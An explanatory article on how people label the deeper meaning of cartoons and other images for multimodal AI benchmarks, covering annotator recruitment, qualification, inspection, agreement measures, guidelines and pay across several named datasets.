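# Labelling what images mean: annotator recruitment, qualification tests, inspector review and agreement

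## What it means to label the meaning of an image

Image meaning is what an image conveys beyond what it visibly shows. A political cartoon has far more of it than a passport photograph. AI researchers also call it deep semantics or image implication. They have built tests of whether multimodal models, which take both images and text as input, can work it out from cartoons, memes, posters and paintings.

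A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers give to many models to compare their scores. A short program can generate the key for an arithmetic benchmark, but people have to write the key for a benchmark about what cartoons mean, because no calculation yields the meaning. The gold-standard label is the answer that a dataset treats as correct. It can be wrong, and a model whose answer differs from it still loses marks.

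An annotator writes or chooses the label for an image. An inspector judges another person's annotation and keeps or drops it. Dataset builders often find these people by crowd-sourcing, which means splitting a large job into small pieces and giving them to many people who answered an open call, usually online.

### Three labels for one cartoon

*Can Large Multimodal Models Uncover Deep Semantics Behind Images?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced DEEPEVAL, a benchmark of 1,001 cartoons from Pinterest, the website Cartoon Movement and Google search. The first cartoon in the paper shows two children at their lessons. One, in a red suit, sits with a book in front of a screen in a bright room and says "Here." The other, in tattered clothes, is studying outside the window and also says "Here."

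That account is roughly the first of the cartoon's labels, the description. The title is "Although Poor, But to Learn" (DEEPEVAL's own English). The meaning begins "Rich or poor, every child has the right to learn" and then urges the viewer to keep learning even when poor. Across the dataset, descriptions average about 50 words, titles 6 and meanings 37.

Anyone with the picture at hand can check most of the description, such as whether there is a window. The title is harder to check because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, many titles with distinct meanings might suit the same image. "Both Present" would fit the two children as well as the title the annotator chose, but it would not single out the poor child as the subject. The meaning is harder still to check, because nobody can draw a right to learn. A viewer has to infer it from the clothes, the window and the repeated word.

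The meaning label also combines two separate claims into a single reading: every child has a right to learn, and the poor child should keep learning. The first is about what society owes children, while the second is advice to the poor child. Someone could accept either one and reject the other.

### Why the meaning is hard to label

A viewer has to infer the meaning of this drawing in several steps. Tattered clothes suggest poverty. The window separates a child who has the room and the screen from a child who has neither. Pupils answer "Here" when a teacher calls the register, so perhaps both children are attending the same lesson, one of them uninvited. From there the viewer moves to a general point about children, schools or effort. A viewer who has never answered a register may take "Here" as a remark about location and miss both the joke and the point.

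Yang and colleagues write that understanding what an image means often takes extensive commonsense knowledge and advanced reasoning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024) add cultural context and the ability to reason about other people's minds. Their benchmark, *II-Bench*, has 1,222 images, including memes, posters, comics and paintings.

Viewers can agree about an image even when they have to infer part of what it shows. *Is Your Image a Good Storyteller?* discusses the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing that psychologists have studied, in which two children try to steal cookies from a jar while their mother is not looking. Viewers have to infer that the woman is the mother, but this is easy and concerns only what is happening in the picture. The two-children cartoon, by contrast, also requires viewers to infer what the artist wants to say about what is happening, and they can disagree about that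 even when they agree on the events.

The French critic Roland Barthes (1977), in *Rhetoric of the Image*, gave the standard account of why what an image shows differs from what it means. He wrote that all images are "polysemous", meaning that a "floating chain" of possible meanings underlies what they show, and the reader picks some and ignores others. His main example is a French advertisement for Panzani pasta, in which packets, a tin, tomatoes, onions and peppers spill from a string bag. At the literal level, a viewer needs only to know what a picture is and what a tomato is. At the symbolic level, Barthes found at least four further meanings. The open bag suggests a return from the market with fresh food to cook at home. The red, green and yellow suggest Italy. The variety of goods suggests that Panzani can supply a whole meal, and the arrangement recalls a still-life painting.

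Each of these depends on what the viewer already knows. Barthes remarked that recognising the Italian flavour takes a specifically French familiarity with tourist stereotypes, and that an Italian would barely notice it. He called this variation "not, however, anarchic", because it follows from differences in practical, national, cultural and aesthetic knowledge, which an analyst can sort into types. He also allowed that one person can hold several readings at once, so an annotator who writes down a single meaning for the two children may have had another in mind and left it out.

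Words in or around a picture narrow its possible meanings. Barthes called this anchorage when a caption steers the reader towards one meaning. His example is a jam advertisement with a few fruits scattered around a ladder. The picture could suggest a poor harvest, but the caption, "as if from your own garden", rules that out. In cartoons he more often saw relay, where the dialogue and the drawing are both fragments of a larger story. The two "Here"s work this way, turning a picture of a rich child and a poor child into one of two pupils claiming to be present.

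A result from Yang and colleagues fits this account. They split a random sample of 200 of their cartoons into those with text and those without. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, picked the annotated meaning for 71% of the 126 cartoons with text and about 43% of the 74 without. The nine other models also did better on cartoons with text, six of them by less than three percentage points. Yang and colleagues credit the models' ability to read text in images. Barthes's account suggests that the cause could instead be that words leave fewer readings open to both the annotator and the model. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two groups contain different cartoons.

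Another difficulty is putting the meaning into words. Barthes complained that symbolic meanings have no vocabulary of their own, and he had to coin "Italianicity" for what the tomato and the pepper convey. Annotators have to use ordinary sentences, so two people who understand the cartoon in the same way will word their labels differently. They may also mean different things when they write the same label, such as "education matters".

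### Correct according to whom

Calling a meaning "correct" implies that it is correct about something. There are at least three candidates, and benchmark creators seldom say which one they mean.

The most natural standard is the maker's intention, by which a label is right if it states what the artist meant. Barthes chose to study advertising because its meaning is undoubtedly intentional and the advertiser wants to convey it as clearly as possible. Liu and colleagues appeal to the same standard when they write that models must infer the deeper meanings that creators intend to express. However, the explanations in their dataset came from 50 undergraduates, not from the creators. The students wrote down what they took the creators to mean, which is good evidence of intention for a plain poster but weaker evidence for an abstract painting.

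For the cartoon of the two children, even that is hard to check, because Yang and colleagues print it without the artist's name or a date. If it came from a campaign to encourage poor pupils, the label is close to perfect. If the artist drew it in anger at a school system that excludes some children, the advice to keep learning badly misses the point, because it asks the poor child to try harder when the artist wanted the child to be let in.

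A second possible standard is the reading that most viewers share, which researchers can find by asking people. DEEPEVAL in effect uses this standard. Yang and colleagues explain that they aimed for consensus among annotators and kept only images with an agreed meaning, excluding those whose meaning caused significant controversy. However, they justify their choice of cartoons by the profound meanings that creators put into them, which appeals to the maker's intention rather than to agreement among viewers.

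The meaning that "most viewers" agree on also depends on who the viewers are. French shoppers may well agree that the Panzani bag suggests Italy, while Italian shoppers agree that it doesn't. Viewers who admire hard study could settle on perseverance for the image of the two children, while viewers who had spent a year fighting for school laptops could settle just as firmly on unfairness.

The remaining standard is the reading of an expert who knows the genre, the symbols and the events behind the picture. If the cartoon dates from the school closures of 2020, "Here", said to a screen, is an answer to the register of an online class. *Political Cartoon* (Wilkinson, 2020), a page from the Philadelphia *Inquirer* on remote schooling, cites an early review that found big inequalities between rich and poor districts in access to technology and in attendance. A reader who knows this will notice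 that only one child has a device, and that the child outside is answering a register that may well count him absent. On this reading, the cartoon is a complaint about unequal access. This is only a possibility, because nobody has supplied the cartoon's date. But it draws on knowledge of the events, whereas the perseverance reading needs only general goodwill towards children who study.

Expert readings also have a weakness, because they may not match what other readers see. *Measuring Inter-subjective Agreement on Units and Attributions in Comics with Annotation Experiments* (Edlin and Reiss, 2023) surveys theories of how comics work and finds that they rest on researchers' judgement, with little testing of whether everyday readers see the same things. When the study tested readers, even a yes-or-no question about whether a panel gives any information about its location needed refinement,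 though location is much closer to what is visible than a meaning such as the right to learn. The paper also points out that readers may disagree because the theorist's concept is badly formed or because the artist intended the ambiguity. In the second case, a label with only one meaning misrepresents what the artist intended.

For many cartoons, the three standards give the same answer. An editorial cartoonist draws for people who look at the page for a few seconds, and so has good reason to make the intended reading the common one. When qualified people agree on a reading, then, it is probably what the artist meant, which is the best argument for a rule like DEEPEVAL's. The drawback is that the rule tends to exclude images on which the standards differ, which take the most skill to interpret. When those images are kept, the choice of standard determines the score. A model that answered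 "unequal access to schooling" for the two children would be right by one standard and wrong by another, though its understanding of the picture would be the same.

### What labelling by majority vote assumes

Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, had a settled way of labelling images before anyone applied it to meaning. They followed the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs first released in 2009. Its builders paid several online workers to say whether each photograph contained a given kind of object, and accepted the label when a convincing majority said yes. *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (Diao and Giunchiglia, 2026) still uses a version of this method. Three people label each image, a label stands if two of them agree, and a fourth person looks at the image if no two do.

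If each of three workers answers a yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is correct about 97% of the time. Majority voting works here because whether the photograph contains a bear is a matter of fact, so a worker who gets it wrong has made a mistake, and mistakes tend to cancel out.

Even labels for objects can be ambiguous. Diao and Giunchiglia found one ImageNet picture filed under "Musical Instrument", "Guitar" and "Acoustic Guitar", and four pictures in another collection all labelled "Brown Bear": an animal, a toy, a stick figure and what looks like a person in a bear costume. They gave annotators visible properties to check instead of bare names, so a goldfinch became a small European finch with a crimson face and yellow-and-black wings. In tasks of 50 images, agreement rose from 0.912 with names alone to 0.974 with properties,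 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This works because annotators can see what makes something a goldfinch, but no list of visible properties would tell them whether the child outside the window stands for perseverance or injustice.

An image's meaning may have no single right answer, so an annotator who disagrees with the majority is not necessarily wrong. Suppose 60% of viewers take the two-children cartoon as encouragement and 40% take it as protest. A majority vote among three viewers will pick encouragement about 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 will pick it about 98% of the time. Adding voters makes the result more certain, but it doesn't make encouragement more correct. The vote measures which reading is more popular, which is what a builder needs if the standard is the shared reading. It does not reveal the artist's intention, and the majority can outvote the one person who recognised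 the event behind the drawing. Some of the 40% may have misread the picture, while others may hold a different but defensible reading, which researchers call human label variation. A count of votes does not distinguish between these two groups.

Voting also needs a preset list of answers, which free-text interpretations don't have. In DEEPEVAL, an annotator writes the meaning of an image and two inspectors then judge it. Unlike the ImageNet workers, the inspectors decide whether someone else's interpretation is good enough to keep, so they can approve one they would never have written themselves.

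## A complete annotation pipeline, step by step

To build DEEPEVAL's answer key, Yang and colleagues recruited and tested people, had some of them write labels and others judge those labels, and then reviewed the results themselves. The cartoon of the two children who both say "Here" went through all of these steps before they added its meaning to the key.

### Recruiting and testing

Yang and colleagues posted a job description on online forums and invited more than 50 applicants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to an online instruction session and a qualification test, which candidates had to pass before getting real annotation work. Applicants chose whether to write labels or inspect them. After the test, Yang and colleagues kept 26 annotators and 18 inspectors.

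That is 44 people out of "over 50". If the phrase means fifty-something, between about one in seven and one in four candidates dropped out or failed. A pass rate that high can mean that the test was easy or that the candidates were strong, and we can't tell which without seeing the questions. Because the split was by preference, the inspectors were applicants who preferred judging to writing, rather than people promoted for annotating well.

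### Writing the labels

Annotators picked cartoons at random from the pool and wrote a description, a title and a meaning for each. They could submit a description or meaning only if it was longer than 80 characters, and a title only if it was longer than 3. The title rule excludes almost nothing, because any four-letter word would pass.

The rule for meanings is stricter, and it may have affected the label for the two-children cartoon. The label's first sentence, "Rich or poor, every child has the right to learn", is 49 characters long with its full stop, so the annotator could not have submitted it alone. The second sentence, which tells poor children to keep learning, brings the total to 88. Perhaps the annotator saw that advice in the drawing, or perhaps they only needed another 32 characters. These counts assume the annotator wrote in English. Yang and colleagues don't say which language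 the annotators used, and a translation would have a different length. Most labels were probably well above the limit, since 80 characters is roughly 15 English words and the average meaning has 37.

If the 26 annotators shared the work evenly, each wrote the labels for 38 or 39 cartoons, or about 4% of the answer key. Because they chose cartoons at random, nobody matched cartoons about a country's politics with annotators who followed that country's politics. Each cartoon also had only one annotator, unless inspectors rejected the first attempt, so DEEPEVAL has no second, independently written meaning to compare with the first.

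### Inspecting them

Two inspectors checked each annotation and could vote to drop it if they thought its quality was low. The annotation was kept unless both voted to drop it, in which case the cartoon went back into the pool for someone to annotate again. If both inspectors also rejected the second annotation, Yang and colleagues removed the cartoon.

They removed a cartoon after two failed rounds, which they took as a sign that its meaning was unclear. Sometimes it would be, but two careless annotators could also get a clear cartoon removed. A label could also enter the key even if one of its two inspectors had rejected it, which fits poorly with the stated aim of keeping only images whose meaning people agreed on. The inspectors made at least 2,002 judgements for the 1,001 finished entries, or about 111 per inspector.

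Yang and colleagues write that they then checked all the annotations themselves, but their flow chart includes the step "Author Randomly Check 50% HITS". A HIT, or human intelligence task, is one unit of crowd work. They mention a full check twice in the text, so the chart may be out of date. If the chart is right, only the two inspectors checked about 500 of the entries. Whatever share they read, the paper's five authors made the final decision on what a cartoon means.

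The surviving meaning then became the correct option in a multiple-choice question, next to three distractors, or wrong options.

### The two quality figures

Yang and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.701 "across all tasks" and call this substantial agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how often two people put the same items into the same categories, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is hard to work out which two people were compared and what categories they used.

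The inspectors' keep-or-drop verdicts are the most likely basis for the kappa, perhaps with separate verdicts for description, title and meaning. It can't compare the written meanings, because they are free text and each cartoon normally had one annotator. Answers to the multiple-choice questions would fit the phrase "all tasks", which Yang and colleagues use for their three types of question, but they report the kappa as part of the inspection phase and made the wrong answer options after that. However, they describe the agreement as "between annotators", a word they use elsewhere for the people who wrote the labels. If the kappa does compare verdicts, it shows that inspectors tended to agree on which labels were acceptable, but not whether two people would have come up with the same meaning.

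The other figure, 4.74 out of 5, is a consistency score. Three annotators rated the description, title and meaning of each image from 1 (complete inconsistency) to 5 (complete consistency). Yang and colleagues don't say what these texts had to be consistent with, but presumably it was each other.

The two-children cartoon would score well on that scale, because its description, title and meaning all concern a poor child who is studying. If another annotator had titled the same drawing "Locked Out" and explained it as a protest against unequal schooling, those texts would have been just as consistent and deserved the same score. A high average is therefore good evidence that annotators did not write careless or contradictory entries, but weak evidence that they read the cartoons correctly.

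### What Yang and colleagues do not report

Anyone who wanted to repeat the procedure, or to judge how strict it was, would need several facts that are missing from the paper:

- What the qualification test contained, what the pass mark was, and whether annotators and inspectors took the same test.
- What the instruction session told people to do when a cartoon seemed to have two meanings.
- What made an annotation "low-quality". An inspector might drop a label for bad grammar, for missing a detail or for a reading that the inspector didn't share, and these are very different reasons.
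- How many annotations the inspectors dropped, and how many cartoons failed both rounds.
- Which judgements the kappa compares, and how many of them there were.
- What the work paid. The annotators took part voluntarily and received "fair compensation", with no amount given.

The most serious omission is probably the number of dropped annotations. If the inspectors rejected only five labels in the whole project, inspection barely changed the dataset, but if they rejected 400, the cartoons that survived may be much easier to interpret than cartoons in general. The number can't be worked out from the image counts. Yang and colleagues write that they collected 1,001 images, screened out duplicates and unclear pictures, and removed cartoons that failed twice, yet they end with 1,001 entries. Taken literally, this means that no step removed anything or that they replaced every loss. More likely,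 they gave the final count in both places, and the starting number is unknown.

The paper shows other signs of hasty writing. Its short passage on licences and pay refers to images "sourced from MathPile", but MathPile is a collection of mathematical texts, so the sentence looks like a leftover from another paper. These signs don't mean the labels are bad, but they are a reason not to put much weight on the exact wording of the procedure.

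### Two benchmarks made by students

For II-Bench, Liu and colleagues collected 20,150 images from illustration websites and filtered them in three steps. Software compared pixels to find and remove copies and near-copies. Other software removed images in which text took up more than a set share of the area. People then discarded images that implied nothing beyond what they showed. Fewer than 2,000 remained, and 1,222 reached the finished benchmark, about 6% of the original collection. The limit on text probably made the annotators' job harder, because words in a picture often narrow down its meaning.

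Fifty undergraduates from various disciplines and institutions annotated the images in II-Bench. For each image, a student recorded its type, subject area, emotional tone, difficulty and rhetorical devices, such as metaphor or exaggeration. The student then explained in writing what the image implied and wrote one to three multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and five distractors. The gold-standard label is therefore a short answer to a particular question, about 14 words long on average, rather than the longer explanation, whereas DEEPEVAL uses the whole written meaning as the correct option.

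Liu and colleagues describe the checking differently in two versions of their paper. In the version published at the AI conference NeurIPS, they say they revised any question that was too easy or that drew different answers from different annotators. They repeated this until at least four of five independent reviewers agreed that the question was accurate, reasonable and difficult. In the preprint, they report that at least three annotators validated each question and that the annotation team settled inconsistencies by consensus, over four rounds of checks. Both accounts could be true of the same work. The four-of-five rule is more useful to report because another team could apply it.

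In *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) followed much the same plan to build CII-Bench, a Chinese counterpart to II-Bench. Several people worked on both. They started with 17,695 images and kept 698 (about 4%), which have 800 questions between them. The 30 annotators were again undergraduates. Every image has the question "What is the implication in this image?", and some have one or two more.

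The main additions are a trial before the writing and double labelling during it. In the trial, the annotators labelled a shared batch of images and discussed the cases on which they differed. This lets a team find out early that, for example, half its members treat every sad picture as social criticism. In the real work, two different annotators labelled each image, and a third party reviewed any significant discrepancy, a step called adjudication. Zhang and colleagues don't define "significant" or say how many cases the third party reviewed.

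Annotators also consulted reference material on an image's cultural background. This matters because 119 of the benchmark's images are paintings. A pine tree or a crane in a traditional Chinese painting has a conventional meaning, and a student who doesn't know it can look it up. Labels made this way are closer to an expert's reading than an ordinary viewer's unaided interpretation would be.

After a final review, some annotations went back to their annotators. At least five people then validated each question over five rounds of checks. Zhang and colleagues still list subjective elements and varying interpretations among their benchmark's limitations, as Liu and colleagues do for II-Bench.

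### A 2026 design with few annotators

*M3R-Bench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used only three main annotators but reported far more about them. Its 1,000 pairs of image and text, in Chinese and English, come from advertisements and social media. It covers metaphor, a narrower kind of image meaning. Annotators decide whether each pair contains a metaphor, what it describes (the target), what it compares the target to (the source), and whether the overall attitude is positive, neutral or negative. In one example, the target is a solar farm and the source is a flowing river. "Environmental protection" would be wrong because it names a theme, not the thing pictured.

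Short fields like these are easier to compare than paragraphs, but they can lose part of an image's meaning. Under Jiang and colleagues' rules, favourable content is positive and criticism is negative, so an annotator who saw encouragement in the two-children cartoon and one who saw protest would probably choose different attitudes, making their disagreement immediately visible. However, if both decided that the drawing contained no metaphor, neither label would mention schools or poverty.

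Jiang and colleagues chose their items for difficulty. Five AI models labelled a large pool of candidates, and a pair entered the benchmark only if no three models agreed on every field. Three postgraduates with backgrounds in computer science or psychology took a two-hour training session, which included borderline cases such as ordinary product displays and exaggerated slogans. They then each labelled all 1,000 pairs independently. They could see the models' proposals, with the models' names removed, and were free to reject them all.

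The three annotators gave the same complete answer for 693 items. A senior annotator re-examined the other 307 and settled on one complete answer for each. A field-by-field majority vote would have been quicker, but it could have produced a combination of target, source and attitude that none of the three had chosen.

The 693 unanimous answers are less independent than they look, because three people who see the same suggestions can settle on the same one. Jiang and colleagues measured agreement on 200 items from outside the benchmark.

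The benchmark also has reference explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled each item and drafted an explanation. If its labels matched the human ones, two annotators checked the draft and corrected it as little as possible. If not, the annotators wrote the explanation themselves. Each of the three main annotators was paid US$10 an hour and spent about 100 hours on the labels and explanations together, or about six minutes per item. It isn't possible to calculate the time per item for DEEPEVAL.

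| | DEEPEVAL | II-Bench | CII-Bench | M3R-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 26 annotators and 18 inspectors, with at least a bachelor's degree | 50 undergraduates | 30 undergraduates | 3 postgraduates and a senior annotator |
| Images | 1,001 collected, 1,001 kept (as stated) | 20,150 collected, 1,222 kept | 17,695 collected, 698 kept | 1,000 on which AI models disagreed |
| Main label | A written meaning | Answers to one to three questions | Answers to one to three questions, one of them fixed | Metaphor, target, source and attitude |
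| Checking | Two inspectors, then the authors | Five reviewers, of whom four must agree (published version) | Two annotators per image, then at least five validators per question | Three independent labels per item |
| If people disagree | One inspector's approval is enough; two failed rounds remove the image | The team revises the question | A third party reviews large discrepancies; the team settles the rest by consensus | The senior annotator decides |

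### Where the disagreements go

The last row of the table has the largest effect on what a finished answer key contains. DEEPEVAL drops any cartoon that fails inspection twice, so it tests models only on cartoons for which someone wrote a meaning that at least one inspector accepted.

II-Bench's team could keep an image and change the question. Suppose reviewers split over whether the two-children cartoon encourages or protests. The team could instead ask which social issue the cartoon concerns, with "access to education" as the only sensible option. Both groups would accept that answer while still disagreeing about the cartoon. This is a fair way to write a test question, but four votes out of five for the question don't show that four reviewers read the image the same way.

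Adjudication keeps both the image and the question, but the label then rests on one person's judgement. In M3R-Bench this applies to 31% of the items, all of which three trained people had already failed to agree on. The share is high partly because Jiang and colleagues picked items on which the models had disagreed, so it can't be used to estimate the share for DEEPEVAL's cartoons.

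## Recruiting and instructing annotators

Students or graduates wrote the labels for all four benchmarks. They are very well suited to showing how young, educated people read a cartoon, but are only a convenient substitute for newspaper readers in general or specialists in political cartoons.

### Where annotators come from

The quickest source of annotators is an open platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, where people sign up to do short paid tasks. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) reports that one series of tasks on another platform, Figure Eight, attracted 504 workers in about six and a half hours and cost $425. Anyone in the world could join, but a third of the contributors came from Venezuela. If that crowd voted on what a cartoon means, an interpretation common among Venezuelans would have a large advantage.

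Platforms also select people within a country. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, reports that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks don't work. That leaves people with a computer, who may well see the two-children cartoon from the perspective of the child inside the window.

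Students are easy for a university team to find, train and question later. But they are similar in age and education, and a 20-year-old may not recognise a politician who left office before they were born. Students also cost more than an open crowd. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a project on labelling narratives in documents, paid four students €912.60 each for about 50 hours, or €18.30 an hour. Annotation companies supply people who label data for a living. Specialists, such as historians of cartooning, have knowledge that the other groups lack, but there are few of them.

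Cost probably doesn't stop builders from finding better-matched people. At $12 an hour and ten minutes per cartoon, one interpretation of each of DEEPEVAL's 1,001 cartoons would cost about $2,000 before platform fees. A second, independent interpretation of each would cost another $2,000.

### Filters before any test

Most platforms let researchers restrict who can see a task. This is useful for a benchmark like *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), in which the behaviour in an image is labelled as appropriate, offensive or neutral in a given country. In one image, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four koi fish. The gift is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while a plate with three fish is harmless. An annotator who doesn't know this won't recognise the gift as offensive.

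Yerukola and colleagues recruited 212 people in 16 countries through Prolific and paid them $12 an hour. They admitted only people from the country in question who had an approval rate of at least 90% and between 20 and 10,000 previous submissions. For some countries they also filtered by ethnicity, such as East Asian for China. Candidates who met these conditions then took a short qualification task.

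The country filter matters most here because it selects people likely to know the custom. But it left about 13 annotators per country on average, three of whom judged each pair of images, and 13 people can't represent every region, class and generation in India or Nigeria.

The approval rate is the share of a worker's past submissions that the people who commissioned them accepted. Requiring a high rate keeps out people who submit junk, but it is poor evidence that someone can interpret a picture.

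Language and education filters are common too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling, used typical filters, recruiting people in the US or UK with English as a first language, at least some college education and an approval rate of 95% or more. These filters make sense when the material is in English. For a collection of cartoons from many countries, they would select annotators who write fluent labels but are unfamiliar with many of the events.

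Recruitment filters can match people on the wrong characteristics, as happened in Edlin and Reiss's comics experiments. For the first experiment, they recruited postgraduates and their friends and partners. For the second, they used Prolific and tried to get a similar group by filtering for British or American people aged 21 to 75 who were fluent in English and had a degree. The first group had average scores on a questionnaire about familiarity with comics, but the Prolific group scored low. The difference did little harm in this case, because both groups gave similar results on the yes-or-no question about a panel's background. It could matter more when the task is to explain a visual metaphor.

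Reputation filters have a larger side effect, which is to exclude new workers. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) used records from a company that helps researchers run studies on MTurk. Most researchers asked for a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks, which excluded roughly 35% of workers because they were new. The most active 5.7% of workers, fewer than 5,000 Americans in a typical year, completed 42% of all tasks. Researchers who expect a broad sample of the public from MTurk may therefore get people who answer questionnaires almost as a job.

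There also seem to be few bad workers for the approval requirement to exclude. Robinson and colleagues cite an attempt to recruit people with approval rates below 90%, which drew 30 responses in ten days. In their own studies, inexperienced workers gave data as good as the usual sample's. Those studies used personality questionnaires, short psychology experiments and attention checks, so they don't show that inexperienced workers interpret images equally well. The records are from 2016 to 2019, and the pool of workers may have changed since then.

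### People who misstate who they are

Filters by country, language or education usually depend on what people say about themselves, and payment gives them a reason to lie. Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, measured how many do. They first surveyed about 1,000 American MTurk workers on their possessions, age, sex and upbringing, when no answer brought an advantage. Later they offered the same people paid studies open only to certain groups, such as kayak owners, and counted how many paid respondents had changed their earlier answer to qualify. In four of the studies, a control group answered the same question when nothing depended on their answer.

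| Requirement | Met it in the first survey | Changed their answer to qualify | Changed it when nothing depended on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | No control group |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | No control group |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

The controls make forgetfulness and new kayak purchases unlikely explanations. The problem is worst for rare characteristics, so it particularly affects projects that recruit annotators from a small group. Suppose that 5% of a platform's workers are Kenyan and that one in ten of the others would claim to be. Out of every 100 workers, five Kenyans and nine or ten impostors would get through, so about two-thirds of the "Kenyan" annotators would be from somewhere else.

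Impostors can also distort the answers. When Sharpe Wessling and colleagues asked which dog food people bought, 90% of impostors named a national brand, compared with 82% of genuine respondents, though the two groups did not differ significantly on many other questions. One explanation they offer for the difference is that impostors want to seem knowledgeable. An annotator pretending to know a country's politics might, for the same reason, invent a confident meaning for a cartoon instead of admitting that they don't recognise the person in it.

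Their main remedy is to ask about the characteristic in an earlier survey, then show the paid study only to people who qualified. Prolific's filters work in much the same way, using answers that members already gave in their profiles. This removes the incentive to lie for one particular study, but members still have an incentive to lie about where they live if another country has more studies to take.

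### Experts and ordinary readers

It is hard to test whether experts read images better, because the test needs a known right answer. *TangPoetryBench* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used pictures that AI models had made to illustrate 320 classical Chinese poems, so the right answer was the poem each picture was made from. Annotators saw each picture with four poems and chose the one they thought it illustrated. The five experts, native Chinese speakers with at least a master's degree, chose correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for crowd workers and 25% expected from guessing. If annotators guessed blindly whenever they didn't recognise the poem, the experts recognised it about 77% of the time and the crowd workers about 67%.

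That advantage is real but modest, and the comparison is rough. Everyone saw a paraphrase in modern Chinese, which helps people who struggle with the classical text. Hu and colleagues also removed annotators whose accuracy was too low, so the 75% may exclude the weakest of the crowd. They don't say whether both groups saw equally difficult pictures. Picking one of four poems is much easier than writing what a picture means, so the gap could be wider for a task like DEEPEVAL's.

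In the comics study, Edlin, an expert on the concept, labelled the same panels as untrained readers and did not consistently disagree with them. One expert is not much evidence, however, and Edlin and Reiss expect that very complex concepts, which require theoretical knowledge, would need hand-picked annotators.

Training can close the gap when the relevant signs are visible. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* describes an earlier project in which South Korean students came close to experts at recognising malaria-infected blood cells after three hours of training. Infected cells look much the same in every country, so the task didn't depend on cultural knowledge. Three hours might be enough to teach someone the conventional symbols of Chinese painting, but not what people learn from following the news for a decade.

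These results suggest choosing annotators who have the knowledge the label requires. For the two-children cartoon, that could mean somebody who followed the school closures of 2020, with or without a degree. A parent who shared one phone among three pupils for a year may judge this cartoon better than a graduate in art history. Munir and colleagues complain that dataset builders usually define expertise by professional certificates and overlook what people know from experience. They cite work in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowd workers.

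### Written guidelines and examples

Guidelines for labelling what images mean should specify whether the label gives the artist's intention or the viewer's own reading, how general it should be, whether annotators may look things up, and what to write when a picture seems to have two meanings. Otherwise, each annotator will decide these questions alone, and some of their disagreement will be about the task rather than the picture.

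Annotators don't always follow a written rule, even when it is reasonably clear. Edlin and Reiss told annotators to ignore any object that a character was using when judging whether a panel's background was "empty" or "detailed". In one panel, a scientific instrument that the characters were using filled most of the space, so the correct answer was "empty". Edlin and one other annotator chose that, and three chose "detailed". Following the rule meant calling a crowded picture "empty", which went against the ordinary meaning of the word.

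The best evidence on how to write instructions comes from medicine. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images taken during operations. The annotators were 708 MTurk workers and 156 employees of four annotation companies. Each image came with one of three sets of instructions: a short text; a longer text with more detail, counterexamples and unusual cases; or the longer text with pictures.

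The longer text alone made no significant difference, but adding pictures made a large one. Rädsch and colleagues counted an annotation as a severe error if it had no overlap with the correct outline. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times the odds with the short text. If one in five annotations had been severe errors with the short text, about one in twelve would be with pictures. The improvement came mostly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossed instruments. Among annotations that found the instrument, pictures did not significantly improve the accuracy of the outline.

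The kind of worker mattered even more than the instructions. Under the same conditions, a company annotator's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of an MTurk worker. Compared with the longer text, the pictures typically reduced severe errors by about a third among company annotators and by 14% among MTurk workers.

Only part of this carries over to cartoons. Surgical instruments have a correct outline, and a picture in the guidelines shows annotators what to look for without changing where the instrument is. An example interpretation of a cartoon could also influence what message annotators find in other cartoons. If the guidelines contained the two-children cartoon with its published label, new annotators would learn how long a label should be and that it should go beyond description. They might also learn that a cartoon about hardship ends in advice, and then write advice for the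 next drawing of a poor child. Several examples with different kinds of message, including one where two readings are acceptable, would probably reduce this risk, but Rädsch's experiment didn't test whether they do.

Outsiders can check for this kind of steering only if they can read the guidelines. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of the recent medical image analysis competitions they examined reported no labelling instructions. According to Rädsch's doctoral thesis, *From Annotation to Validation* (2026), the medical imaging society that registers these competitions has since required future ones to publish their instructions.

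### Pay

The way dataset builders pay annotators can matter as much as the amount. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reviews research on payment and finds that a flat rate per item rewards speed over accuracy, because slow, careful annotators earn very little per hour. The problem is worse when items vary in difficulty, as cartoons do. A captioned joke may take two minutes to label and a wordless drawing fifteen, so a flat rate pays the least per hour for the images that need the most interpretation. Bonuses for accuracy can help if the criteria are clear, but when a cartoon's meaning is contested, they may just reward agreement with the other annotators.

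*CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of paired news articles, paid crowd workers $0.26 per pair, a rate meant to match Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. This assumes about 14 minutes per pair, so anyone who took twice as long earned half the minimum wage. The project also rejected answers that lost a majority vote, which would normally penalise workers with unusual but reasonable views. It partly offset this by still paying $0.15 to workers who had left a valid comment that followed the instructions. A cartoon project could do the same at little cost, and would also collect the reasons for minority readings.

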